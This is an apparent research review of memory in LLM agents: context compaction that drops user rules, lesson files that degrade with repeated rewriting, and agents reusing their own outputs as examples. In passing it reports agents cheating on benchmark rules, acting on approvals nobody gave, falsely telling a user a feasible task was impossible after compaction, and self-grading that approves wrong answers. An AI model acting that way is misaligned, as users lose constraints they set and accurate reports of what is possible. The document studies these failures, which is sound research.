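A one-round test can't distinguish between these cases, so the 81% from real sessions is weak evidence of how much an agent will still know after a week. The large differences between types of constraint make it unlikely that all items are equally fragile. But the plateau in the second row requires seven in ten items to have no risk of being lost. A risk of 1% per round would be hard to notice in a short test, but it would remove nearly two thirds of those items over 100 rounds. Once a summary drops a rule that appears nowhere else, the agent can't recover it unless the user repeats it.

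In Zahn and Chana's results, the first round of summarising kept 91%, the second kept 68% of what was left, and the third kept 74% of what was left after that. This fits neither equal fragility, which predicts the same share each time, nor a fixed mixture, which predicts a rising share. The sharp fall after the first round suggests that conditions changed, perhaps because each summary had to cover more work.

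As with self-corrected answers, the number of constraints in a summary can stay steady while the constraints themselves keep changing. If each stretch of work adds five constraints and each compaction keeps 80% of those present, the number left after compaction settles at 20, because 0.8 × (20 + 5) = 20. Any particular constraint still has only an 11% chance of lasting ten compactions.

### Why benchmark scores can hide the loss

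When Salle and colleagues lowered the threshold for compaction from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, GPT-5.4 went from about 2 compactions per run to 15. Its scores and those of Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, got worse on one benchmark, which involves reproducing research papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

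Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are unusually favourable to compaction. The goal never changes, nobody interrupts with new instructions, and the agent saves its work in files that it can read again. A rule against using the internet, however, exists only in the conversation. The main score measures the finished product, so an agent can forget the rule without losing points.

However, the agents that broke ProgramBench's rules started before the first compaction, so missing rules don't explain why they started. The experiment measured which rules the summaries left out, but did not show that the omissions caused cheating.

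### Weaker influence and misplaced caution

Information that survives a summary may still have less effect on what the agent does next. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can look up earlier information again. At each decision point, they sampled 24 next actions from each of several versions of the context and compared them with the actions chosen from the full history. They scored the difference from 0, for the same choices, to 1, for no overlap. It was 0.149 when the context kept recent events word for word after an older summary, 0.233 when a new summary absorbed those events, and 0.289 when the events were missing. Compared with keeping recent events word for word, summarising them raised the difference more than half as much as removing them did.

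Min and colleagues had the agent continue from the same point with and without compaction. With the summary, its first action failed or was blocked about 11 percentage points more often, and it repeated earlier actions more. Dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, at limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Summarising was clearly better only at the tightest limit, where the agent solved 73% of tasks with summaries and 42% when the oldest text was dropped. These limits are far below those of most working agents, and the study's diagnosis rests on one model, MiniMax-M3.

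Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined how a summary can change an agent's caution. In one session they found, a user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so, but its context was compacted before it had written the code. Afterwards, it told the user that intercepting the copy function was impossible and built a workaround.

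Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. With the software's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The agent had made the decision in its private reasoning, which the summariser did not receive. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that interception could not be done, and some agents then treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves.

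Six of the uncompacted agents raised similar doubts but resolved them, usually within a step or two. After compaction, the agent had to settle the question again, and it often chose the more cautious answer. The Qwen agent's behaviour had no clear link to how negative the summary was, so the missing resolution may have mattered more than the false claim. With another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, none of 20 runs with the default summary kept to the plan.

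Woolford and Suzuki chose this single case because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the rates don't show how common the problem is. Summaries can also make agents less cautious. Woolford and Suzuki cite a study by Chu in which agents acted on approvals that appeared in summaries but that nobody had given.

### Keeping the originals retrievable

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) calls compaction reversible if the system archives the raw history, not just an earlier summary, and can retrieve it. The simplest archive is a text file, which takes little space, but the model has to process any retrieved text again. Chai and colleagues avoid this by saving the internal numbers that the model computed when it first read the text. Their system raised success on long programming tasks from 43.8% to 48.4%. However, it needs much more storage than text does, and it requires control of the software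 that runs the model, which most developers who use a commercial model don't have.

An archive also helps only if the agent searches it, and an agent that has lost a rule against deleting emails has no obvious reason to look for that rule. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but no model's score improved beyond the margin of error. On the research-paper benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

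Zahn and Chana's alternative design stores each fact as a separate database entry, with a subject, a relation and a value, and finds it by an exact key. It recovered every constraint in their test. But a model must first convert each statement into this form, and the lookup failed for 20% of questions with unusual wording. The design also retrieves a fact only when a question leads to the right entry. For rules, it may be safer to keep all the user's messages word for word in the context, although they take up more space as the session goes on.

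### Telling the agent what was removed

Woolford and Suzuki's compaction tool keeps every user message and all the agent's visible text, shortens tool calls, and removes tool results and private reasoning. It also gives the agent a description of what was removed, a warning that earlier claims may need checking, and a way to search the original session. The agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs with this tool, compared with 13 with the default summary.

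Removing the explanatory notices lowered this to 20 of 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). In a version that could not retrieve the old reasoning, the agent still kept to its plan in 40 of 70 runs. GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 14 of 20 runs with the same version. The word-for-word record was therefore probably the main reason the agent kept to its plan. The notices did change what the agent searched for. With them, 8 of 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without them.

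The notices take up only a few lines. The record takes up more space because the agent's own text keeps accumulating, and a long enough session would eventually need another way to shorten the record.

### Discarding old summaries

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFFCOMPACTION*, avoid summaries of summaries altogether. If L(t) is the text added since the last compaction, their method produces

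C(t) = compact(L(t))

and throws C(t−1) away. Fixed rules do the shortening, so no model rewrites anything. They keep the system prompt, the user's first message and the most recent turns in full. From older turns they keep the first 300 characters of the agent's reasoning, a short record of each tool call, and tool results of up to 500 characters. The agent can repeat a call if it needs a longer result.

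On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 with a context limit of 16,000 tokens solved 61% of the tasks with this method and 55% with summaries. With its full context window it solved 59%, at about twice the cost. On another set of programming tasks, the method beat summaries by only one to two percentage points.

After two compactions, nothing from a given stretch of work remains in the context directly. Some of it survives indirectly, because the agent wrote its later text while the older block was still there. The user's first message is preserved, but a rule that the user adds halfway through will be lost unless the agent happens to restate it. Nguyen and colleagues' tests could hardly detect this problem, because their tasks have fixed goals and the agent's work stays in files. Salle and colleagues found that lost rules barely affect the score under these same conditions.

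## Why can an agent's written lessons get worse with more updates?

An agent carries a file of lessons from task to task and may revise it hundreds of times, whereas a compaction summary has to last only until the job is finished. In several experiments, such a file helped at first and then became less useful, sometimes until the agent did worse than with no file. A revision can drop details, merge lessons that don't belong together, or remove the conditions under which a lesson holds, and the next revision starts from the damaged text. Agents that kept raw episodes of the same tasks often did as well as agents with lesson files, or better, but raw episodes soon become too long to read in full.

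### Context collapse

The best-known example of context collapse comes from the 2025 paper on Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, with a model that rewrote the whole file of lessons at every step. At step 60 the file held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no stored lessons.

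If the file had only lost its contents, accuracy should have returned to about 63.7%. It fell 6.6 points lower, perhaps because the remaining text was misleading, but chance or Dynamic Cheatsheet's different instructions could also explain the difference.

This is one case from one run, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. But even a small risk adds up under the replace rule, because every rewrite could lose the whole file.

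### How ACE updates its file

ACE splits the work among three calls to a model and leaves the final merge to ordinary code:

1. The "generator" attempts a task with the lesson file in its context and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The "reflector" reads the record of the attempt, along with the correct answer or the result of running the code if either is available. It works out what went right or wrong, in up to five rounds.
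3. The "curator" turns these findings into a few short new entries.
4. Code adds the new entries to the file and updates the counts of how often each old entry helped or harmed. It also compares entries by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or only when the file gets too long.

No model ever rewrites the whole file. One bad output can add a bad entry, but it can't erase the others.

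ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector had the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it had only the results of running the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested a version of ACE that rewrote the lessons in full instead of updating them item by item. On the standard test tasks, the average was 53.3% with no lessons, 56.9% with full rewrites and 70.3% with itemised updates, so most of the gain came from itemising the updates.

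Poor feedback can also make the lessons worse. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it trained with correct answers. When it learned during the test without them, accuracy fell to 67.3%. In another experiment, a reflector deliberately produced harmful lessons. Accuracy was still 76.1% when it did this at every fifth step, but dropped to 66.7% at every step.

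### Lessons that help at first

ACE's gains come from comparing a finished file with no file, so we can't tell from them whether an earlier version of the file was better. A different group, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), tracked how useful lessons were as the updates continued in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave the models correct solutions, or records of tasks the models had already solved, so that faulty experience could not explain faulty lessons.

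The experiment compared three ways of using the same records. In the one-pass condition, a model reads all the records together and writes its lessons once. In the streamed condition, it reads them in small batches and updates the lessons after each batch, as a working agent would have to. In the raw-episode condition, the model writes no lessons and has the records themselves in its context.

Streamed lessons often helped at first and then stopped helping. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the score peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the test ended at 100 updates, sometimes to below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, lessons from 8 records gave a success rate of 64%, but lessons from 128 records gave 20%, the same as no lessons. On ALFWorld's household tasks, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass over the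 same records.

A good starting file did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote one for ALFWorld, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept updating it. The file became less useful to all three models that used it. This shows that a weak model can make good notes worse by updating them, but GPT-5.4 might have done less damage if it had updated the file itself.

Context length doesn't seem to be why the lessons get worse. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues lengthened GPT-5.4's prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens by adding unrelated puzzles, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points.

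### Failing on problems already solved

The most striking test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver works out a rule from pairs of example grids. The solver had to write a program that applied the rule. Each rule selected certain objects, such as the largest, and changed them, for example by giving them a new colour. The puzzles fell into six families, one for each way of selecting objects.

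GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly and updated its lessons after each one, with the correct solution always available. By round 10, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%), whereas lessons written in one pass left accuracy at or near 100%. The paper's abstract says the model "fails on 54%", but the body gives 54% as the model's accuracy.

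Over ten repeats of the experiment, the gap was smaller, and a single pass no longer looked harmless. Accuracy averaged 55.8% with streamed lessons and 70.0% with one-pass lessons.

Part of the fall from 100% may have nothing to do with memory. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 38 puzzles, it will solve about 19, and on a second attempt only about half of those. Choosing puzzles because the model has solved them therefore makes some decline likely even if nothing changes.

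A larger check helps separate the two effects, using 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. An epoch is one pass through all 33 puzzles.

| | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After 1 epoch of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first drop, of 3.4 points, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 5 points), and the way the puzzles were selected could explain it. The later drop from 55.1% to 38.5% is better evidence that the lessons got worse. Both figures come from runs that used lessons, on puzzles that had already been chosen, so selection affects them equally.

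After one epoch, the model never solved 11 of the puzzles (right-hand column), so its accuracy on the other 22 must have averaged 83%. The lessons had made the model much more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others, while its overall average barely changed. After ten epochs, its accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had dropped to 64%.

### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three faults in the lessons: wrong grouping, lost conditions of use, and overfitting.

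Wrong grouping happens when a model draws one lesson from tasks that need different methods. A model that could choose what to keep had stored examples from all six puzzle families only after seeing 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged families. Dylan Zhang's web article about the study, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, reproduces a lesson for puzzles about objects inside a frame. Under this lesson, the solver finds an object of the same shape outside the frame and marks the inner object's centre with the outer object's colour. These steps mix in ideas from two other families, and no family requires the combination.

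A lesson can also lose the conditions that made it true. One ScienceWorld lesson recommends a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, although many such tasks require cooling or freezing. Over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that combined lessons from all the tasks so far in one file scored 203 points less in total (about 14 per task) than an agent that wrote new lessons for each task. As judged by a model, overgeneralised lessons accumulated about five times as fast in the combined file.

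*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found a similar loss in memories about people. With repeated rewriting, the memories increasingly misstated when an event happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or complete. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. On questions that depended on a particular memory, distorting that memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, almost as much as removing it.

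Overfitting means that a lesson describes the examples instead of the method behind them. When the model repeatedly saw puzzles from only one family, its accuracy held up on exact repeats but collapsed on slight variations. Dylan Zhang illustrates overfitting with a lesson about recolouring the largest object. The first version mentions "max size", but after 50 rounds it refers only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute". This seems a better example of lost detail than of overfitting, since the final version is too vague to use even on the original puzzle.

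A faulty lesson does more harm if the model trusts it. With one set of degraded lessons, an automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The gain came mainly from telling the solver to treat any lesson as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. In WebShop, one entry encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying, and deleting it alone raised the success rate.

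Dylan Zhang explains the decline as drift towards the model's own idea of a good lesson, in a loop that has no fixed point. This drift resembles the result for Bayesian learners, whose languages end up reflecting their shared prior. But those learners reach a stationary distribution, so drift towards a prior is a form of convergence. The puzzle experiment also supplied the correct solutions in every round. In the coin example, fresh evidence of that kind kept the estimate partway to the truth, so the model's prior is probably not the whole explanation. The model must also have made poor use of the solutions it was given.

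### Which part of the update does the damage?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do in each update. The model updated its lessons after each of 400 puzzles and was tested on 50 new puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

| What each update allowed | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Adding, deleting and rewriting lessons in place | 43.2% |
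| Adding only | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting | 64.0% |
| Adding only, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0% |
| No lessons, only raw episodes | 76.6% |

The first and third rows differ only in whether the model could rewrite existing lessons, and rewriting lowered the result by 20.8 points. The second and fourth differ only in whether the model could see the earlier lessons while writing new ones, and seeing them lowered the result by 20 points. The two effects are about equal in these figures, although the paper calls in-place rewriting the most damaging step. Deletion raised the append-only result by 14 points.

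In the last step of the table, from 70.0% to 76.6%, the lessons may have scored lower than the raw episodes because they lost the code, not because drawing a lesson was itself a problem. The raw episodes in that row contained the programs that solved each puzzle. Raw episodes written in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as lessons written without seeing the earlier ones.

The three middle rows probably come from single runs, in which each puzzle is worth two points, while the first and last rows are averages of ten runs. The first result had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs, so its difference from the append-only result could be chance. The two 20-point differences are harder to explain by chance.

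Hiding the earlier lessons isn't a practical solution. When the model updated after every eight puzzles, hiding them lowered accuracy from 60% to 52% after 100 steps. The model also wrote nearly five times as many entries because it couldn't see what it had already written, and the file eventually outgrew the context window.

Less frequent updates worked better. With rewriting allowed, final accuracy was 59.0% when the model updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated them after every puzzle. A larger batch gives the model more examples to compare before it decides which ones belong together, and leads to fewer rewrites.

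### Lessons compared with raw episodes

The clearest comparison comes from ALFWorld, where Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated each test four times. The Agent Workflow Memory method turns past episodes into reusable routines.

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 51% |
| All raw episodes | 91% | 82% |
| ACE | 75% | 60% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69% | 46% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57% | 48% |

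ACE's lessons helped both models, but the raw episodes the lessons came from helped far more. Raw episodes probably work especially well on ALFWorld because its tasks come in a few types, so the steps that solved one task are close to those needed for another of the same type.

On AppWorld, neither approach won consistently. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE completed 74% of tasks, compared with 66% for all the raw episodes and 70% for the best selection of them. With Qwen3.5-27B, ACE scored 76% when it had correct answers and 65% when it did not, compared with 73% for raw episodes. With GPT-5.4-mini, raw episodes beat both versions of ACE. These results often fall short of the minimum expected of a method for writing lessons, which is to beat the records it starts from.

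### Agents that manage their own memory

Letting an agent choose what to summarise might avoid these problems. In one version of the puzzle experiment, the model had separate stores for raw episodes and lessons, and at each step it could keep an episode, delete an entry or write a lesson. It quickly filled the episode store and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, it generally solved more puzzles than a model that had to turn everything into lessons.

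Nearly all the benefit came from the episodes. The solver kept almost the entire gain when it could read only the episodes, but did no better than without memory when it could read only the lessons. A version that could not write lessons did as well as the full system.

Access to the episodes seems to matter more than the freedom to choose when to write lessons. A separate set of ten repeated runs compared a model that had this freedom with one that had to write lessons. The model that could choose ended 6 points ahead when both updated after every puzzle, but 8 points behind when they updated after every eight puzzles and 4 points behind when they updated after every 32.

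Zhang, Lin and colleagues also gave four stronger models full control over their memory through OpenCode, a general programming agent. Each model could inspect, revise and delete anything it had stored.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

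All four models finished below their best accuracy, which came between steps 32 and 128. Some of this drop could be chance, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. If a model's true accuracy never changed and each of eight measurements varied by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest would still be about 6 points above the last on average. The 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are far too large to be explained by chance alone, but the other two models' falls of 12 and 10 points are less certain to be real declines.

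The comparison with no memory avoids this problem, and its results are mixed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 ended equal to its score, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above.

### Does ACE hold up?

ACE's itemised updates prevent the sudden loss seen in Dynamic Cheatsheet, but its file failed in other ways in later tests. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, each of the seven published memory systems fell from its best point in at least one setting. ACE's accuracy on AppWorld fell by 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. These figures have the same weakness as the best points in the table above, though a fall of 50 points is too large to be noise. They also don't show whether ACE ended below the score without memory.

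The file can also grow too big. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) ran ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a 200,000-token context window. On TRACE, a benchmark of mixed tasks, the file outgrew the window, and the average score was 0.05, compared with 0.64 without memory. On StreamBench, where the file passed 130,000 tokens, the score was 0.17, compared with 0.60 without memory. But on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, ACE gained 1.8 points. Goel and colleagues were testing a rival system, and a size limit on ACE's file might have prevented the worst failures.

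*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed such growth in more detail, using a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a version of ACE that could only add entries, with its clean-up step switched off. On FiNER, accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps. After 1,000 steps, the file held 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy was 6.85%. In 72% of the final cases the model gave no recognisable answer, which suggests that it could no longer pick out the task instructions from so much text.

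They then allowed the curator to revise, merge or delete entries, one operation at a time. Each operation improved on the add-only version on both financial tests. Allowing all three together worked less well than merging alone, though adding a memory of confirmed mistakes made up for this. The full system scored 59.7% on FiNER, against 53.6% for the best version of the add-only file. These are single runs, but they complicate the earlier finding that constant in-place rewriting made a useful file worse, since careful revision can improve a cluttered one.

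*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent support for ACE. The researchers reran ACE at IBM with DeepSeek-V3.2, and it raised the share of AppWorld tasks completed from 72.0% to 80.4%. Their own system merged 290 lessons into 191 guidelines and raised the share from 79.8% to 89.3%. It started higher because it used a different prompt, but the two methods added similar amounts.

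Their results also show why short files can be worse. When they asked a model for a small set of highly relevant rules, it produced twelve that "read well" but added only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson each, and a summariser tends to discard lessons that occur only once. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer guidelines, completing 55.4% of tasks with about 29 selected guidelines and 51.2% with all 199.

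A lesson that recurred often could still be wrong. In Jayaram and colleagues' system, many episodes produced the lesson that the agent should keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook a full first page for the last one and stopped. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand because the system counted how often a lesson occurred but could not detect that it was wrong.

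Their system wrote its guidelines from a finished set of records and didn't change them afterwards. It therefore resembles the one-pass condition, and its success fits the finding that one pass does less harm than a series of updates. But the number of updates doesn't fully explain why ACE did well in its own tests, because it went through the training tasks up to five times. The stronger model, the clean-up step and the quality of the feedback may all have contributed.

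### Replies and related findings

*Hippo* (2026) reports the same pattern in the memory systems it used for comparison, which at first outperformed an agent without memory but later did worse than it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, accepts the finding and warns that summarising too early can turn incomplete evidence into lasting generalisations.

*Memory Contagion* (2026) replies more directly, arguing that good summarising would not be enough. In its experiments, agents had biased experiences and a perfect procedure for turning them into lessons, but the bias still spread to later behaviour. The effect was detectable when only 20% of the memories were biased. Keeping raw episodes instead of lessons does not prevent this, because the bias is in the original record.

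Repeated updates can also improve a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) traces an ALFWorld lesson about using a desk lamp. The lesson began as a single operation and gained support as it worked with other kinds of object. In the same run, the agent failed to find an apple and a potato in early searches. After finding such objects in later episodes, it revised its stored account to attribute the failures to the cost of the search. These are chosen examples from one run, so they show that updates can correct a mistaken conclusion but not how often they do.

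### The limits of keeping every episode

Raw episodes avoid the damage caused by rewriting, but they take up a lot of space. In context-length tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens. At that rate, about 1,600 puzzles would fill a one-million-token window, and the record of a long programming job is far longer than a puzzle. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that raw history needs no extra model calls to prepare but is practical only when there is little of it.

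More episodes do not always help, even when they fit in the context. In WebShop, GPT-5-mini averaged 63 out of 100 with 32 episodes and 53 with all of them. An agent can search for the relevant episodes instead, but the search may return many copies of the same experience. Jayaram and colleagues describe five tasks that all led to the same discovery about pages of results, and those five records can crowd out different advice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, reports a similar weakness in a benchmark where irrelevant episodes used up the context.

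An episode also contains details specific to the task it records. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a programming agent that caused errors by copying exact commands from a record of a different kind of task, but succeeded with the help of a general lesson. An agent that moves between projects therefore needs a way to separate the method from these details, and written lessons are meant to provide it.

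Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents can't rely on raw records alone in the long term. They recommend keeping the episodes as evidence and writing lessons selectively, after enough examples have accumulated. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that each lesson should keep a link to the episodes behind it. An agent could then check the advice about pages of results by looking up the original tasks and seeing what the page limit had been, but only if something led it to doubt the advice.

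## What happens when a model reuses its own past outputs as examples?

Storing raw episodes avoids losing details through rewriting, but mistakes can still spread from one episode to another. The agent imitates old outputs and saves the results as new examples, so it can copy a mistake from an old record into new ones. How far mistakes spread depends mainly on how often the agent copies them and how many wrong outputs a filter keeps out of the store.

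### How the loop works

For each new task, the model reads the records of the most similar past tasks as examples, and the software then adds the model's output to the stored records.

Designers reuse a model's past outputs as examples because relevant examples help. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) found that choosing records to suit the task, rather than using one fixed record, improved reliability over repeated runs by 20.8 points and robustness to variations of a task by 23.2 points.

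Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital data by writing short programs. When a user asks how many patients came in March, it mistakenly counts visits instead of patients, so anyone who came twice is counted twice. The question for April is nearly identical, so the software retrieves the March program from the agent's memory, and the agent changes only the date. The memory now holds two examples of the same mistake, so deleting the March record would no longer remove it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou warn of this kind of feedback in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), although they too found that raw records worked better than stored lessons on average.

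### Agents repeat what similar records did

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output often closely resembles the stored output. They call this tendency experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, presented at the ACL conference in July. The resemblance alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. Changing what the store contains gives better evidence.

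They tested four agents, mainly running on GPT-4o-mini. RegAgent predicts the value of a hidden mathematical function, EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's route for the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. Each started with a small store of correct examples and followed one of several rules for adding to it. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a slide presentation about the study, lists these success rates:

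| What the software adds | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5% | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Every output | 55.5% | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Outputs GPT-4o-mini approves | 63.2% | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| Outputs GPT-4.1-mini approves | 65.8% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| Outputs a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini approves | 67.4% | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
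| Outputs that pass a check against the right answer | 71.0% | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

For RegAgent, increasingly strict limits on the size of the error stood in for the judges.

For all four agents, saving every output was worse than saving none, and saving only outputs that passed the strict check was best. An agent can therefore learn from its own work, but the result depends heavily on the filter. The strict check stands in for a human reviewer, and a working agent usually has no such check. The specially trained judge needed 300 labelled examples for each type of task.

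The 2025 version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* also tests how errors spread by comparing a driving agent with an error-free version that retrieved the same past tasks, but with reference routes from human driving in place of the agent's own stored routes. When the agent saved everything, or relied on a model as judge, it fell steadily further behind the error-free version. With the strict check, it caught up and after about 2,000 tasks did better, perhaps because the human routes weren't always the best examples.

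The widening gap is consistent with errors passing from record to record. It could also arise because the agent's own routes make up a growing share of the store, even if no error is copied twice.

### Correct records that mislead

A stored output can be correct for its own task and still be a bad example for another. A program that correctly counts hospital visits will mislead an agent that has to count patients, and the search software may rate the two questions as nearly identical. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. A filter that checks each output before storing it can't catch the problem, because the output is correct.

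One solution is to use the result of each later task as a quality label for the records the agent retrieved for that task. Once a record has been retrieved at least five times, the software deletes it if its average result is below a threshold. For EHRAgent with the strict check, the threshold was 0.7.

With strict checking throughout, this rule raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.7% to 42.1% and the CIC-IoT agent's from 85.4% to 89.6%. AgentDriver gained less than a point, and RegAgent lost about one. In the 2025 version, also deleting records the agent had stopped using cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 248 without reducing accuracy.

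Xiong and colleagues describe these labels as free because the agent has to do the later tasks anyway, but the labels still depend on knowing whether it succeeded. When a model judged the later results in the 2025 version, the same deletion rule lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. A good record may also get a low score because it was used alongside a bad one (EHRAgent reads four at a time) or on a run of hard questions.

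### When does the share of wrong records grow?

A simple mathematical model shows how copying and filtering interact. Suppose the store starts with 100 records, 20 of them wrong, and the software retrieves one at random for each task. When the retrieved record is wrong, the agent copies it half the time. In all other cases, including when the record is right, the agent makes a mistake at its own error rate, b. The software stores every output and deletes nothing.

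If p is the share of wrong records, the probability that the next output is wrong is

e(p) = b + 0.5p(1 − b)

The share tends to grow when e(p) is greater than p and to shrink when e(p) is less than p. The two are equal at

p = 2b / (1 + b)

If an agent never made mistakes of its own, the share of wrong records would gradually fall towards zero. If its own error rate, b, is 5%, the share falls from 20% towards 9.5%. With b = 15%, the first new output is wrong with probability 23.5%, and the share rises towards 26.1%. From a starting share of 20%, the share rises if b is above about 11% and falls if b is below that.

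Now add a filter that removes 80% of wrong outputs and keeps all the right ones. The share of wrong records among those added becomes

q(p) = 0.2e(p) / (0.2e(p) + 1 − e(p))

With b = 15%, only 5.8% of the first additions are wrong. The table gives the approximate expected share of wrong records as the store grows.

| Agent's own error rate | Filter | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records | Limit |
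|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% | 12.7% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 15% | None | 20% | 24.5% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
| 15% | Removes 80% of wrong outputs | 20% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

The share changes more and more slowly because each new record is a smaller part of the store. In the limit, the agent without the filter makes mistakes on 26.1% of tasks. The agent with the filter makes mistakes on 16.6%, close to the 15% it would have with a clean store.

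The result depends on the assumption that correct records don't help. If the agent also copied correct records half the time, and they always gave the right answer, the share of wrong records without filtering would settle at 15%, the agent's own error rate. In this model, copying raises the long-run share above that rate only if wrong records spread more easily than correct ones. This might happen, for example, because copying some correct records produces new mistakes.

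### How good are real filters?

An agent that grades its own outputs may remove far fewer than 80% of the wrong ones. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. In the example above, with b = 15% and every right answer kept, the share of wrong records would settle between about 6% and 12% at these approval rates.

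Asadolahi and colleagues used a similar formula for the loop and measured how bad records affected an agent that writes database queries. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of trusted records it retrieved that were wrong was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in its error rate.

Adding more judges didn't help much, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between the stored scores and the truth was 0.22 with Claude Haiku's own grades, 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, and 0.27 when the votes of three GPT-5.4 models were averaged. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

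Even a poorly filtered memory store can be better than none. The database agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with memories it had graded itself, and 56.9% when a separate check that had no access to the right answers lowered the scores of suspect memories.

### Stores that end mostly true or mostly false

The worked example has a single end point because the error rate rises linearly with the share of wrong records. If the error rate instead rises slowly at first and then steeply, a store can have two end points, and which one it approaches may depend on chance.

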